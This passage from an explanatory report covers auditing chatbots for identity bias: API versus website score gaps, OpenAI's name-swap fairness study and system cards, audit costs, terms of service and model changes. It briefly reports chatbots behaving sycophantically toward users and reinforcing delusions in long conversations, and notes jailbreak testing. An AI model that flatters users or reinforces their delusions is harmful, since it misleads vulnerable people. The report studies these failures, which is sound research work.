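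The seven systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website (95 percent confidence interval, 1.2 to 5.6). Every system scored higher through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark.

One benchmark, a test of sycophancy, contributed much of the average gap between API and website results. It uses 100 pairs of posts in which someone asks whether they behaved badly. The writer was in the right in one post of each pair and in the wrong in the other, and a model counts as sycophantic if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 27 percent of pairs through the API and 56 percent on the website. Without this benchmark, the simple average of the gaps would fall from 3.5 to 2.4 points. It is also the only one of the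 nine benchmarks that measures how a model treats the person it is talking to, so whether people use the API or the website may matter more for that kind of behaviour than for factual questions.

Each item in BBQ, the social-bias benchmark, has a description of two people, a question about them and three possible answers, one of which is "Not enough information". Wang and colleagues used 200 of its questions. For five systems, they also repeated the API test using versions of the hidden system prompts that people have circulated online. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

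| System | API | API with circulated system prompt | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 92.4 | 93.9 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | Not tested | 84.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 93.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.1 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 94.0 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 94.2 | Not tested | 91.3 |

GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse on the website. The API lead of 1.3 points is only two or three questions out of 200, so another sample of questions might not reproduce it. Either way, the API scores would not have been a good basis for choosing the less biased of the two models.

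BBQ tests whether a model gives stereotyped answers about other people. The user has no stated identity, so the scores don't measure how the product would treat a user named Tyrone. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, because some BBQ questions contain the answer, and a model loses points if it replies "Not enough information" to those.

### Can an auditor reproduce the website through the API?

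If the hidden instructions explained the gap, an auditor could add them to API requests and avoid the website. Across all nine benchmarks, the circulated prompts barely changed the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues report that its average size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (Averaging their published gaps for the individual tests gives 3.8 and 4.2 points, which leads to the same conclusion.)

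That average combines large effects in both directions. On BBQ, the prompts brought four of the five systems closer to their website scores and reduced the average gap from 2.5 to 1.4 points. With the prompts, GPT 5.3 also scored ahead of GPT 5.4, as it did on the website. On the sycophancy test, however, Gemini 3 Flash Fast scored 86 percent through the API, 67 percent on the website and 56 percent with the circulated prompt, so the prompt made it more sycophantic than the website version. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and the real ones might work better.

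Other settings helped even less. Changing the amount of reasoning significantly affected accuracy in only one of eight tests, and changing how randomly the model chose its words did so in none of eight.

The API and the chatbot product may not run the same model, since Wang and colleagues could only match each product to the API model with the closest name. Their accounts were all on paid plans, so users of the free products may get responses that differ from both.

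### A lower score for everyone is not a bias

An auditor who wants to know whether the website treats groups differently has to compare the gaps between groups on the API and the website, not accuracy. Suppose a model tells 80 percent of Black users and 82 percent of white users to see a doctor through the API, and 76 and 78 percent on the website. The website gives the advice less often, but the racial gap is two points on both. If the website's figures were 74 and 80 percent, its gap would be six points, and the API test would have missed two thirds of it.

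The quantity to estimate is therefore

$$\hat{\Delta} = \bar{D}_{\text{chat}} - \bar{D}_{\text{API}}$$

where each D is the average paired difference between groups by one route. The uncertainties of the two estimates add up, so detecting a change of size δ with 80 percent power takes roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(F_{\text{chat}}+F_{\text{API}})}{\delta^2}$$

pairs by each route, where F is the noise floor.

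Chatbot websites are harder to audit than APIs because their answers are less consistent. On BBQ, with each answer scored as right or wrong, two runs of the same question with GPT 5.4 Thinking disagreed about 4.5 percent of the time through the API and 9 percent on the website. At those rates, detecting a change of two points takes about 2,650 pairs through the API and another 2,650 on the website. An ordinary API audit needs about 900 pairs to detect a change of that size. The website pairs alone would require 5,300 chats, and providers' terms may restrict the browser automation needed to run them.

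Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) offer a partial template for such a test. They tested Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus directly for dialect bias and compared its output with that of an imitation they built on the GPT-4o mini API.

### Conversations about delusions

The differences between API and chat product responses can be much larger in long, emotional conversations. Kirgis and colleagues had a language model play a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or explored pseudoscience. It held 14 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using both the API and the chat product. For the chat product, research assistants copied every message across by hand. OpenAI described the API versions in its documentation as the models used in ChatGPT.

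Two people graded each reply for several behaviours, rating the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per turn.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-4o, API | ChatGPT-4o, chat | ChatGPT-5, API | ChatGPT-5, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |

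ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as much in the chat product as through the API. The ratio is very uncertain because each route had only 14 conversations. The 95 percent confidence interval for the chat score runs from about 0.08 to 1.54, so even if the API score were exact, the ratio could range from 4 to 77. Someone who tested only the API would still have concluded that ChatGPT-4o almost never suggests help.

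This matters for identity audits because a behaviour that hardly occurs can't differ much between groups. If an auditor had used the API to compare how often ChatGPT-4o referred immigrants and other users to sources of help, both rates would have been close to zero. The audit would have found no gap, even if the product treated the groups differently.

The direction reversed with ChatGPT-5, where the chat product referred users to help less than the API did, though that difference could be due to chance. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results. The gap also depended on conversation length. ChatGPT-4o at first reinforced delusions more through the API than in the chat product, but the two were similar after about 15 turns.

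### The dispute over voting answers

In autumn 2026, a company challenged a study of seven chatbots, partly because of how the study accessed them. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the study, which used questions that voters commonly type into Google. The nonprofit's founder, Gardner (2026), reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

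Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's 2 November story on the study. According to the summary, an Anthropic spokesperson objected that the testers had done part of the testing through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them comparable.

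Anthropic's objection is plausible because it was improving the Claude chatbot at the time in ways that an API test could miss. In mid-October it announced that the chatbot would draw on official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). It also changed the default instructions on its website to improve replies to people who ask how to vote.

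The same problem arose in 2024, when Proof News tested several models on election questions through APIs. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* notes that Anthropic afterwards announced a trial of a pop-up that would send Claude users with election questions to an official-information site. Neither an API test nor a website test that saves only the answer's text can capture a pop-up, because it is not part of the model's reply.

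But Anthropic's objection doesn't show that website users got better answers. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, all three Claude models scored lower on the website, though web search was off and answers to voting questions depend heavily on it. The testers' reply is hard to assess because "comparable" could mean equal error rates or just similar wording, and Gardner gives no figures for the comparison. If Claude is wrong a third of the time on both the API and the website, about 1,500 answers from each would usually be enough to show that the error rates are within five percentage points of each other. The study had already collected more than 150,000 answers in all.

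Testing through an API also affects how to interpret the study's result for Spanish. In Spanish, 32 percent of voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Spanish-speaking voters using the chatbot products would probably get refusals too, but they may not encounter the failed API requests.

NPR ran a smaller test with three invented New York voters. Four of the five chatbots eventually gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. This difference may be due to the issues the voters raised rather than their political identities. The liberal asked about abortion rights and the conservative about guns, and candidates are easy to sort on both issues, while the independent asked about the cost of living. Few users are likely to see such lists, since Anthropic's *Preparing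 for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for make up about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude.

### Memory and personalised sessions

Wang et al. and Kirgis et al. both excluded memory from their tests, though it may be the layer that matters most for identity. Suppose a user mentions, while asking for a recipe, that she is fasting for Ramadan. Without memory, the cue affects only that conversation. Memory lets the product apply it to later questions about pay, law or health, even when she doesn't mention religion and may have forgotten that she ever did.

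Some evidence suggests that chatbots respond differently in real users' sessions than in sessions with no history. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compared API-style calls, which carry no history, with real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions. Wang and colleagues cite it as showing that personalisation can produce different responses to identical prompts. That doesn't establish that the responses differ by race, sex or religion.

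Researchers can imitate a chatbot's memory through an API, as Tonneau and colleagues did with a stored note about the user's name. But they chose the note and included it with every question. A real product selects what to store and when to use it, and an outsider may not be able to see the text that reached the model. If two accounts whose users state different religions get the same salary advice, the religion may have had no effect on the model, or the product may never have sent it.

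Asking questions also changes the memory. After 50 questions about salary, an account's history consists largely of those questions, so later ones no longer repeat the same test. Temporary chats avoid this only by leaving memory out, so an auditor needs many accounts and can ask each one only a few questions.

Auditors can construct the account histories themselves. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a test in early 2026 that compared Google's AI in a private browsing session with the same service in an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. To test for religious bias, an auditor could create pairs of new accounts and give both the same conversations, except that one mentions Ramadan where the other mentions Lent. Each account counts as one case, however many questions the auditor asks through it, because all its replies share one history.

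The alternative is to recruit real users and have them all ask the same questions. The auditor then loses the matched pairs, since nobody can supply the history they would have had as a member of another group. With one question per user, the earlier calculation for two separate groups applies, and detecting a two-point difference takes 9,800 users per group. With m questions each, the number is

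$$n = 9{,}800 \times \frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

where ρ is the correlation between replies to the same user. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.05, the auditor needs about 960 users per group, and with a correlation of 0.2, about 2,350. Such a study would measure what each group actually receives. It could not separate the effect of a user's identity from that of everything else in the user's history.

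## What can a provider measure that outsiders cannot, and what does it publish?

OpenAI can test how ChatGPT treats users without recruiting any, by taking a real message, changing the sender's name and generating the reply again. Eloundou and colleagues did this using 1.1 million prompts, and found that names led to harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of replies. OpenAI was still testing the effect of names in July 2026, but it now publishes much less about the results.

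### Replaying real chats under other names

The prompts came from ChatGPT Plus subscribers between late 2023 and 9 January 2024. OpenAI removed personal details and used only chats it had permission to analyze in this way. The researchers kept only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

ChatGPT can get a user's name from its memory, which may store a note such as "User's name is Ashley", or from custom instructions, an optional profile where the user may write "My name is Ashley". At the time of the study, it had access to the user's name in about 15 percent of chats. The researchers used 350 first names associated with men or women and with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. For each prompt, they generated replies for randomly chosen names from two groups, matching gender when they compared races. Memory and custom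 instructions produced very similar patterns of gender stereotypes (a correlation of 0.97).

GPT-4o compared the replies, so that staff would not have to read private chats. It gave the researchers statistics and short descriptions of patterns. When people needed examples to design or check the method, they used messages from LMSYS and WildChat, two public collections of conversations. GPT-4o also sorted the private prompts into nine domains, such as employment, and 66 tasks, such as creating a résumé. These tasks covered only about a third of the prompts.

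### How GPT-4o scored stereotypes

One public prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. A stereotyped pair of replies would suggest teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man, but the same pair could arise by chance. If ChatGPT picked each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of pairs would fit the stereotype and another quarter would reverse it.

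Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reversed pairs from the stereotyped ones and averaged over prompts:

$$H = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_F(x)-h_R(x)\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, h_F is the share of its pairs that fit a harmful stereotype, and h_R is the share that reverse it. Suppose ChatGPT gives teaching projects to 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men. Then 36 percent of pairs fit the stereotype and 16 percent reverse it, so the score is 20 percent, the same as the gap between women and men. Random variation inflates the flip rate, but not this score or the paired contrast.

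When the researchers first showed GPT-4o which group had received each reply, it classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the group labels. They fixed this by hiding the groups and having GPT-4o choose which reply a stereotype would assign to a woman and which to a man, or answer that there was no harmful stereotype. GPT-4o evaluated every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

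They then gave public chats to human raters, with equal numbers of men and women for the gender questions and a balance of racial groups for the race questions. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), reports that GPT-4o agreed with the raters on gender more than 90 percent of the time. Agreement can look high when most pairs contain no stereotype, but GPT-4o's scores also correlated strongly with the raters' average judgments. Both measures were weaker for race.

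### What the study found

| Replies compared | Net rate of harmful gender stereotypes |
|---|---|
| Random English prompts, all models tested | Below 0.1% |
| "Write a story", GPT-3.5 Turbo | Above 2% |
| Any of the 66 tasks, the other models | Below 1% |

Stories had the highest rates, probably because the model has to invent so much. The average over all prompts would not have shown this. Small changes in wording also mattered. In the ECE example, asking for "some" projects instead of "5" removed the difference between the two names.

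GPT-4o flagged fewer harmful stereotypes about race than about gender in most domains, though slightly more in travel. Since its ratings matched human ratings less closely on race, the low rates could mean that racial stereotypes were rare or that GPT-4o missed some. When the researchers compared men and women within each racial group, gender stereotypes were most common for white-sounding names and least common for Asian-sounding ones.

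GPT-4o also rated the replies on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy, clarity and politeness. Eloundou and colleagues found no statistically significant differences by gender or race. In its summary, OpenAI makes the stronger claim that ChatGPT "gives equally high-quality answers" regardless of the name. Supporting that claim would require an equivalence test, although a study of this size would probably have detected a large difference.

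To find differences they hadn't thought to look for, the researchers used GPT-4o to compare batches of paired replies and suggest patterns. GPT-4o then merged similar suggestions and checked every pair for each one, and the researchers kept the patterns that differed significantly between groups. Users with women's names got friendlier and simpler language slightly more often, and stories tended to have a protagonist of the user's apparent gender, which some users may like. Human raters didn't always see the features that GPT-4o identified, so these findings are less certain than the gender stereotype scores.

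### The effect of later training

OpenAI could also test versions of its models that it never released. Eloundou and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training that rewards preferred replies. Across four models and several tasks, stereotype scores were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning.

For example, before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini interpreted the prompt "What is 44:4" as a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa, and as a question about chromosomes in genetic algorithms for a user named Anthony. The finished model answered both users that 44 divided by 4 is 11. This may illustrate how training could reduce stereotypes without teaching the model anything about gender, because interpreting and answering a request correctly leaves less room for associations with a name.

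Comparing earlier and later versions of a model gives better evidence about the cause of a difference than any comparison between separate products, because the versions share the same initial training. It doesn't show which part of the reinforcement learning helped.

### What outsiders can repeat

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that privacy prevents others from reproducing their results directly. They published the system messages that gave ChatGPT a user's profile, so that researchers could imitate this setup through the API with any name, religion, age or disability.

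| What OpenAI used | The nearest substitute for an outsider |
|---|---|
| Private first messages from ChatGPT users | LMSYS, WildChat or messages that volunteers donate |
| ChatGPT's own memory and custom instructions | The system messages published in 2024, sent through the API |
| Versions from before reinforcement learning | None for closed models; some open-weight developers release early versions |
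| GPT-4o's token probabilities for scoring | A judge that still returns probabilities, or repeated sampling |

Outsiders' lack of access to users' chats is the most serious obstacle. People who contribute to public chat collections may make different requests than ChatGPT's subscribers do, and the stereotype rate depends heavily on the task. An outsider could estimate the rate for stories fairly well but would not know how often people ask for them.

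The cost also rises quickly when the fault is rare. Suppose 0.2 percent of pairs fit a stereotype and 0.1 percent reverse it, so the net rate is 0.1 percent. The number of pairs needed to detect that rate with 80 percent power is about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(h_F+h_R)}{H^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.003}{0.001^2} \approx 23{,}500$$

To do this separately for all 66 tasks, an auditor would need about 1.6 million pairs, and would have to generate two replies and collect two judgments for each. OpenAI can run such a test on its own computers.

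The published system messages are also from 2024. ChatGPT may now pass on a user's profile differently.

### What the study leaves out

The study covers English-language chats and first names associated with two genders and four racial groups. It doesn't cover what people reveal through dialect, religion or earlier conversations. Like other name swaps, the replay also misses differences that arise from how people write. OpenAI holds chats that could show such differences, but this study did not use them for that purpose.

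The subjects were paying users, and the study examined only the first reply. A small difference in that reply could grow or disappear as the conversation continues.

OpenAI designed the study, ran it on its own products, used its own model, GPT-4o, as the judge and decided what to publish. It published some unflattering results, including the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo and the judge's weaker agreement with people on race. That makes the study more credible, but outsiders still can't check the private data. Having other companies' models judge the same replies would at least have shown whether GPT-4o was lenient towards OpenAI's models.

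A test of ChatGPT also doesn't cover every product built on OpenAI's models. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes providers from deployers, such as the payments company Klarna, whose assistant uses OpenAI's models. A provider can't fully foresee how a deployer will modify or use a model, so neither party's tests can replace the other's.

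### What the 2026 system cards report

In 2024 OpenAI announced that it had added the method to its standard tests and would use it to inform decisions about releasing models. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 (its report on the model's safety and testing) describes a newer version of the name test. The user first gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, the model greets the user, and the user then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. OpenAI uses GPT-4o to judge whether the replies differ in a harmfully stereotyped way.

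The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI chose because GPT-4o mini showed high rates of bias on them. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten. The published scores are 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.00997 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, which show no steady improvement. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5's score is within the confidence intervals of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but doesn't publish them, so readers can't work out how large a change the test could have missed.

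If these scores are on the same scale as those from 2024, they are around 1 percent, or about ten times the earlier rate for random prompts. That increase wouldn't show that ChatGPT became more biased, because the new prompts may be more than ten times as hard as ordinary ones, and every conversation now begins with a name. The card does not reconcile the two sets of figures, so readers cannot determine from it either the current rate or how it has changed since 2024.

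Choosing prompts on which GPT-4o mini did badly can also favor newer models. Some of those bad results were probably due to chance or to quirks of that model, so a newer model will tend to do better on the same prompts even if it is equally biased overall, and the test will miss prompts that only the newer model handles badly.

In July 2026, OpenAI described the same test for GPT-5.6 but gave the result only as a chart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which also covers GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, has 12 main sections, none of them about bias or fairness. If OpenAI still runs the name test, it no longer gives the results their own section.

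| Model or company | Test by user identity | Result published | Test data released |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Men's and women's names | Scores for four models, without intervals | Sample request only |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Men's and women's names | Chart only | Sample request only |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna | No main section on bias or fairness | None in a dedicated section | None in a dedicated section |
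| Anthropic, 2026 cards | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Google, 2026 cards | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The 2024 study included race, but the 2026 name tests do not, so readers have no current figure for it. Weak agreement between the judge, GPT-4o, and people on racial stereotypes would be a good reason to improve the judge.

The GPT-6 card does cover age. ChatGPT applies stricter rules to users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, for instance on romantic role-play and dangerous challenges. OpenAI reports that Astra followed these rules better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories tested. The scores measure how well the model carries out this deliberate personalisation, not whether OpenAI mistakes adults from some groups for minors more often than adults from others.

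Disclosure has also declined more widely. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose, reported that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new criteria and covered additional companies, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Developers disclosed especially little about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models, a category that includes differences between groups of real users.

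### Are the reasons for withholding detail good ones?

Privacy is a strong reason not to release the chats. People tell ChatGPT about their health, work and relationships, and removing names doesn't always make a message anonymous. But privacy doesn't justify leaving out confidence intervals, the number of replies or the average score for each task, because these don't identify anyone. The 2024 study showed that a company can publish detailed statistics without publishing conversations.

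Trade secrecy could reasonably cover unreleased versions of a model or the software that selects memories. It is a weak reason to withhold a bias score, because a competitor would learn little from it about how to build a model. Providers can also share confidential material with outsiders without making it public. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave four private testing organisations controlled access, including feedback on which safeguards had blocked a request. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had two days of access to a near-final version's reasoning. The bias sections of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards mention no outside evaluator.

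Security is another reason to withhold details. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its report on safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, partly because the full version could help attackers. A list of requests for fairy tales is unlikely to pose the same risk.

Contamination is a more serious concern. Published prompts can end up in a model's training data, and a developer could train a model to ignore names on those 600 prompts without making it fairer elsewhere. OpenAI keeps one of its biology tests unpublished for this reason. But a company could still train its model on an unpublished test, since it controls both the test and the training.

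A provider could publish some of its fairness prompts and keep the rest private. A much better score on the published ones would suggest that the model had learned the test. OpenAI already does something similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra came from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. A provider could also release old fairness prompts when it replaces them.

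## What do cost, usage rules and unannounced model changes do to an audit?

OpenAI can replay a million chats on its own computers, but outsiders pay for every reply. The earlier example audit needed 1,960 pairs of prompts to detect a gap of two percentage points between two names. Testing eight identities (each combination of four races and two sexes) with the same 1,960 prompts takes 15,680 calls. At December 2026 prices, one round costs between $5 and $414, and hidden reasoning and repeats can raise the highest figure to almost $17,000. Time can limit an audit more than money does, because the same calls take at least 13 days on a chat website and the provider may change the model before they finish.

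### What the calls cost

Suppose each prompt has 300 tokens and each reply 600, or roughly 450 words. With R rounds and r tokens of hidden reasoning per call, the cost in dollars is

$$C = \frac{15{,}680 \times R \times \left[300\,p_{\text{in}} + (600+r)\,p_{\text{out}}\right]}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where p_in and p_out are the prices of a million input and output tokens. One round without reasoning uses 4.7 million input tokens and 9.4 million output tokens.

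Among the leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports the same prices for Fable, and Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at half those prices. Among the small models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 both cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, according to OpenAI and to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026) lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.30 and $2.50.

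| Model | One round, no reasoning | One round, 2,000 reasoning tokens per call | Ten rounds with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $414 | $1,668 | $16,684 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $414 | $1,668 | $16,684 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $207 | $834 | $8,342 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $25 | $103 | $1,033 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $5 | $21 | $209 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5 | $21 | $209 |

The figures in the first column are too low for some of these models, because providers bill reasoning as output and auditors can't switch it off in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Haiku 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, asked Haiku to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost 0.09 cents at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.4 cents at the highest, which used more than 67,000 output tokens. At 3.4 cents a call, the audit would cost about $530 instead of $5. A question about salaries probably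 needs far less reasoning than a drawing, but the auditor should measure this in a pilot before setting a budget. Choosing a lower setting to save money also changes what the audit tests, because customers may use a higher one.

Using a model to judge the replies adds to the cost. If the judge takes in 1,200 tokens per reply (the prompt, the reply and the scoring rules) and generates 500, including its reasoning, judging one round would cost $464 with GPT-6.2 Astra and about $6 with GPT-6 Luna. If Luna wrote the replies, judging them with Astra would cost over twenty times as much as generating them. People also have to check some of the scores. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 answers by hand, which would take 21 hours at one minute each and could easily cost more than all the calls to a small model.

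Ten rounds with Astra as both subject and judge cost about $21,300. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google Cloud's price list both show batch processing at half price, which would reduce this to about $10,700. However, the auditor can't control when each prompt in a batch runs, so all eight versions of a prompt should go into the same batch.

These sums are based on 1,960 prompts, which is enough for a single comparison. Comparing seven groups with white men requires a stricter threshold, and using a significance level of 0.05/7 for each comparison raises the number of prompts needed by about 60 percent.

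Prices also change quickly. Gemini 4 Carbon doubled in price on 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended, and Fable 5.2 costs 20 percent less than its predecessor. Haiku's price per token fell by 90 percent between versions 4.5 and 5.5, but the same text uses about 30 percent more tokens in the newer version. A published audit should therefore report its token counts as well as its cost, so that others can work out the cost of repeating it.

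### Is an open-weight model cheaper?

Running an open-weight model may cost about as much as calling a small closed one. Suppose a rented machine costs $3 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens per second across many parallel requests. It would generate the 9.4 million output tokens in 2.6 hours, for about $8. A larger model needs more hardware or more time.

Auditors can also pay a company to host the model. For *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) spent $7.20 on 36,918 calls to hosted open-weight models, although each call was for only a one-word answer.

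Using token probabilities saves more, because they can replace the ten rounds if the model doesn't reason before it answers. This makes some very large designs affordable. Kearney and colleagues, for example, combined 8,011 conversations with 102 medical questions, which took about 817,000 prompts per model. At that scale, even 500 tokens of reasoning per prompt would cost more than $16,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra.

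### Who pays?

Kearney and colleagues relied on free credits from Groq, a company that hosts models, to run Llama 3, even though it is an open-weight model. Vohra and Ravikiran paid for their calls to Gemini with cloud credits from Google's Gemini Academic Program. Neither paper's acknowledgements describe any conditions on the credits.

The two gifts carry different risks. Groq didn't develop Llama, so it had little stake in whether the model treated people equally. Google paid for an audit of its own model, and that audit found no significant differences. Nothing suggests that the money affected the result, and Vohra and Ravikiran released their prompts and raw replies, so others can check the analysis. But a provider that funds audits can choose whom to fund and whether to renew, and a researcher who wants more funding has a reason not to embarrass the provider.

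Credits can also influence which models researchers study. A team with free access to one company's models may test those thoroughly and leave out a competitor's. The table suggests that audits of small models no longer require donated credits, since most research groups can afford $209. A group may still need them to audit a leading model with ten rounds and a judge, especially if it wants to repeat the audit after every release.

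### Chat websites and usage rules

Chat websites limit how fast anyone can ask questions. Wang and colleagues capped their software at 150 chats every three hours to stay within providers' limits and avoid bot detection, and paused it for two hours whenever it reached a limit. At that pace, running 15,680 chats on one product takes 13 days nonstop, and ten rounds take more than four months.

Real projects take longer than the cap alone would require. Wang and colleagues needed about 7,300 chats for each of their seven systems. The cap would have allowed this in six days per system, but data collection ran from 6 March to 24 May, even though they ran systems in parallel. They used eleven new accounts: five for ChatGPT, three for Claude and three for Gemini.

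Wang and colleagues, discussing the tool they released, warn that terms of service may restrict browser automation even for research. An API is designed to take automated requests, but rules about content and publication can still apply. Before starting, an auditor should check each provider's terms on automated access, published comparisons, and prompts that a safety system could wrongly flag as abuse, such as messages about self-harm. The auditor should also keep a dated copy of the terms, since the provider may revise them during the audit.

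A provider can end an audit early by suspending the auditor's account. To limit the damage, the auditor can send all eight identity versions of one prompt, in random order, before starting on the next. If the account closes after 5,000 calls, 625 prompts are complete, which is still enough to reliably detect a gap of 3.5 percentage points, though no longer one of 2. An auditor who had worked through one identity at a time would have complete data for two identities, partial data for a third and none for the other five.

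Google offers some Gemini models for free through its API, but it uses the content to improve its products, which it doesn't do with paying customers' content. An auditor who uses the free service may therefore be supplying test questions for the training of later models.

Special access programmes often serve purposes other than auditing. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, to approved internal research through a "trusted-access program", which doesn't help someone studying how ChatGPT treats users. Google's academic credits paid for Vohra and Ravikiran's ordinary API calls. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, which let customers train some closed models further. The service no longer accepts new users. Outsiders could have used such a service to test whether a little extra training brings back a bias that safety training had suppressed.

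### Models that change or disappear

An alias is a model name that a provider can redirect to a different model. OpenAI lists two for cybersecurity, both ending in "latest", and says in its price list that it will move them to newer models and adjust the price. Wang and colleagues reached GPT-5.3 through an alias and GPT-5.4 through a name that includes a date, 5 March 2026. Someone repeating the study can request the dated version of GPT-5.4 for as long as OpenAI offers it, but the alias used for GPT-5.3 may lead to another model by then.

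An auditor can't tell from an undated model name whether the model has changed. OpenAI, for example, lists the default version of GPT-6 Astra as "gpt-6-astra". Google warns that its preview models may change before they become stable.

A change during the audit can create a false gap between groups. If the update raises the rate of "Yes" by c for everyone, and a share s of each group's calls come after it, then

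$$\text{false gap} = (s_J - s_L)\,c$$

for Jamal and Logan. Suppose the rate rises by five percentage points, and 70 percent of Jamal's calls but only 50 percent of Logan's come after the update. Jamal will appear to have an advantage of one point, half the difference the audit was meant to detect. Sending the versions together makes the two shares equal and removes this error.

A model change during an audit can still distort the result. If the old model had a gap of four points, the new one has none, and each answered half the calls, the measured gap will be two points, which is wrong for both models. The auditor should therefore check for changes during the run and report results from before and after any change separately.

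Models can also become unavailable. Parikh collected answers from 106 models between July and October 2026, and three of them left the hosting service before the second half of the runs. Once a provider retires a model, nobody can ask it new questions, so people can check a disputed finding only against the prompts and replies that the auditor saved. Even with a complete record, another team may not be able to continue a saved conversation. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5's stored reasoning works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one.

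Repeating an audit on the same model won't reproduce the same replies either. Many closed models no longer accept a seed, and temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output. Parikh cites a test in which the open-weight Qwen3 235B gave 80 different completions to one prompt in 1,000 attempts at temperature 0. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they couldn't control sampling in two of their five models, and that their equivalence tests don't account for variation between runs. This makes their limit on the ranking penalty for Black job applicants somewhat less certain than it appears.

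### Which model answered?

Auditors often reach models through resellers such as OpenRouter, which may pass a request to any of several hosts. Parikh developed a cheap way to check which model is answering. He asked 94 models, closed and open-weight, 96 questions such as "Name a sound" and "Name a poet", with instructions to reply in one word. He asked each question eight times and counted the answers. To identify an unknown model, he asks it some of the same questions and estimates how likely each of the 94 candidates was to give each reply:

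$$\hat{p} = \frac{k+0.1}{K+0.1\,V}$$

Here k is the number of times the candidate gave that answer to that question before, K is the total number of answers it gave to that question, and V is one more than the number of different answers that all the models together gave. A candidate's score is the sum of the logarithms of these estimates, and the candidate with the highest score is the best match.

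Suppose one candidate said "thunder" in six of its eight answers, another never did, and V is 20. The fraction is 6.1/10 for the first candidate and 0.1/10 for the second, so a single reply of "thunder" is 61 times as likely to come from the first as from the second. Adding the logarithms of these fractions across questions combines the evidence.

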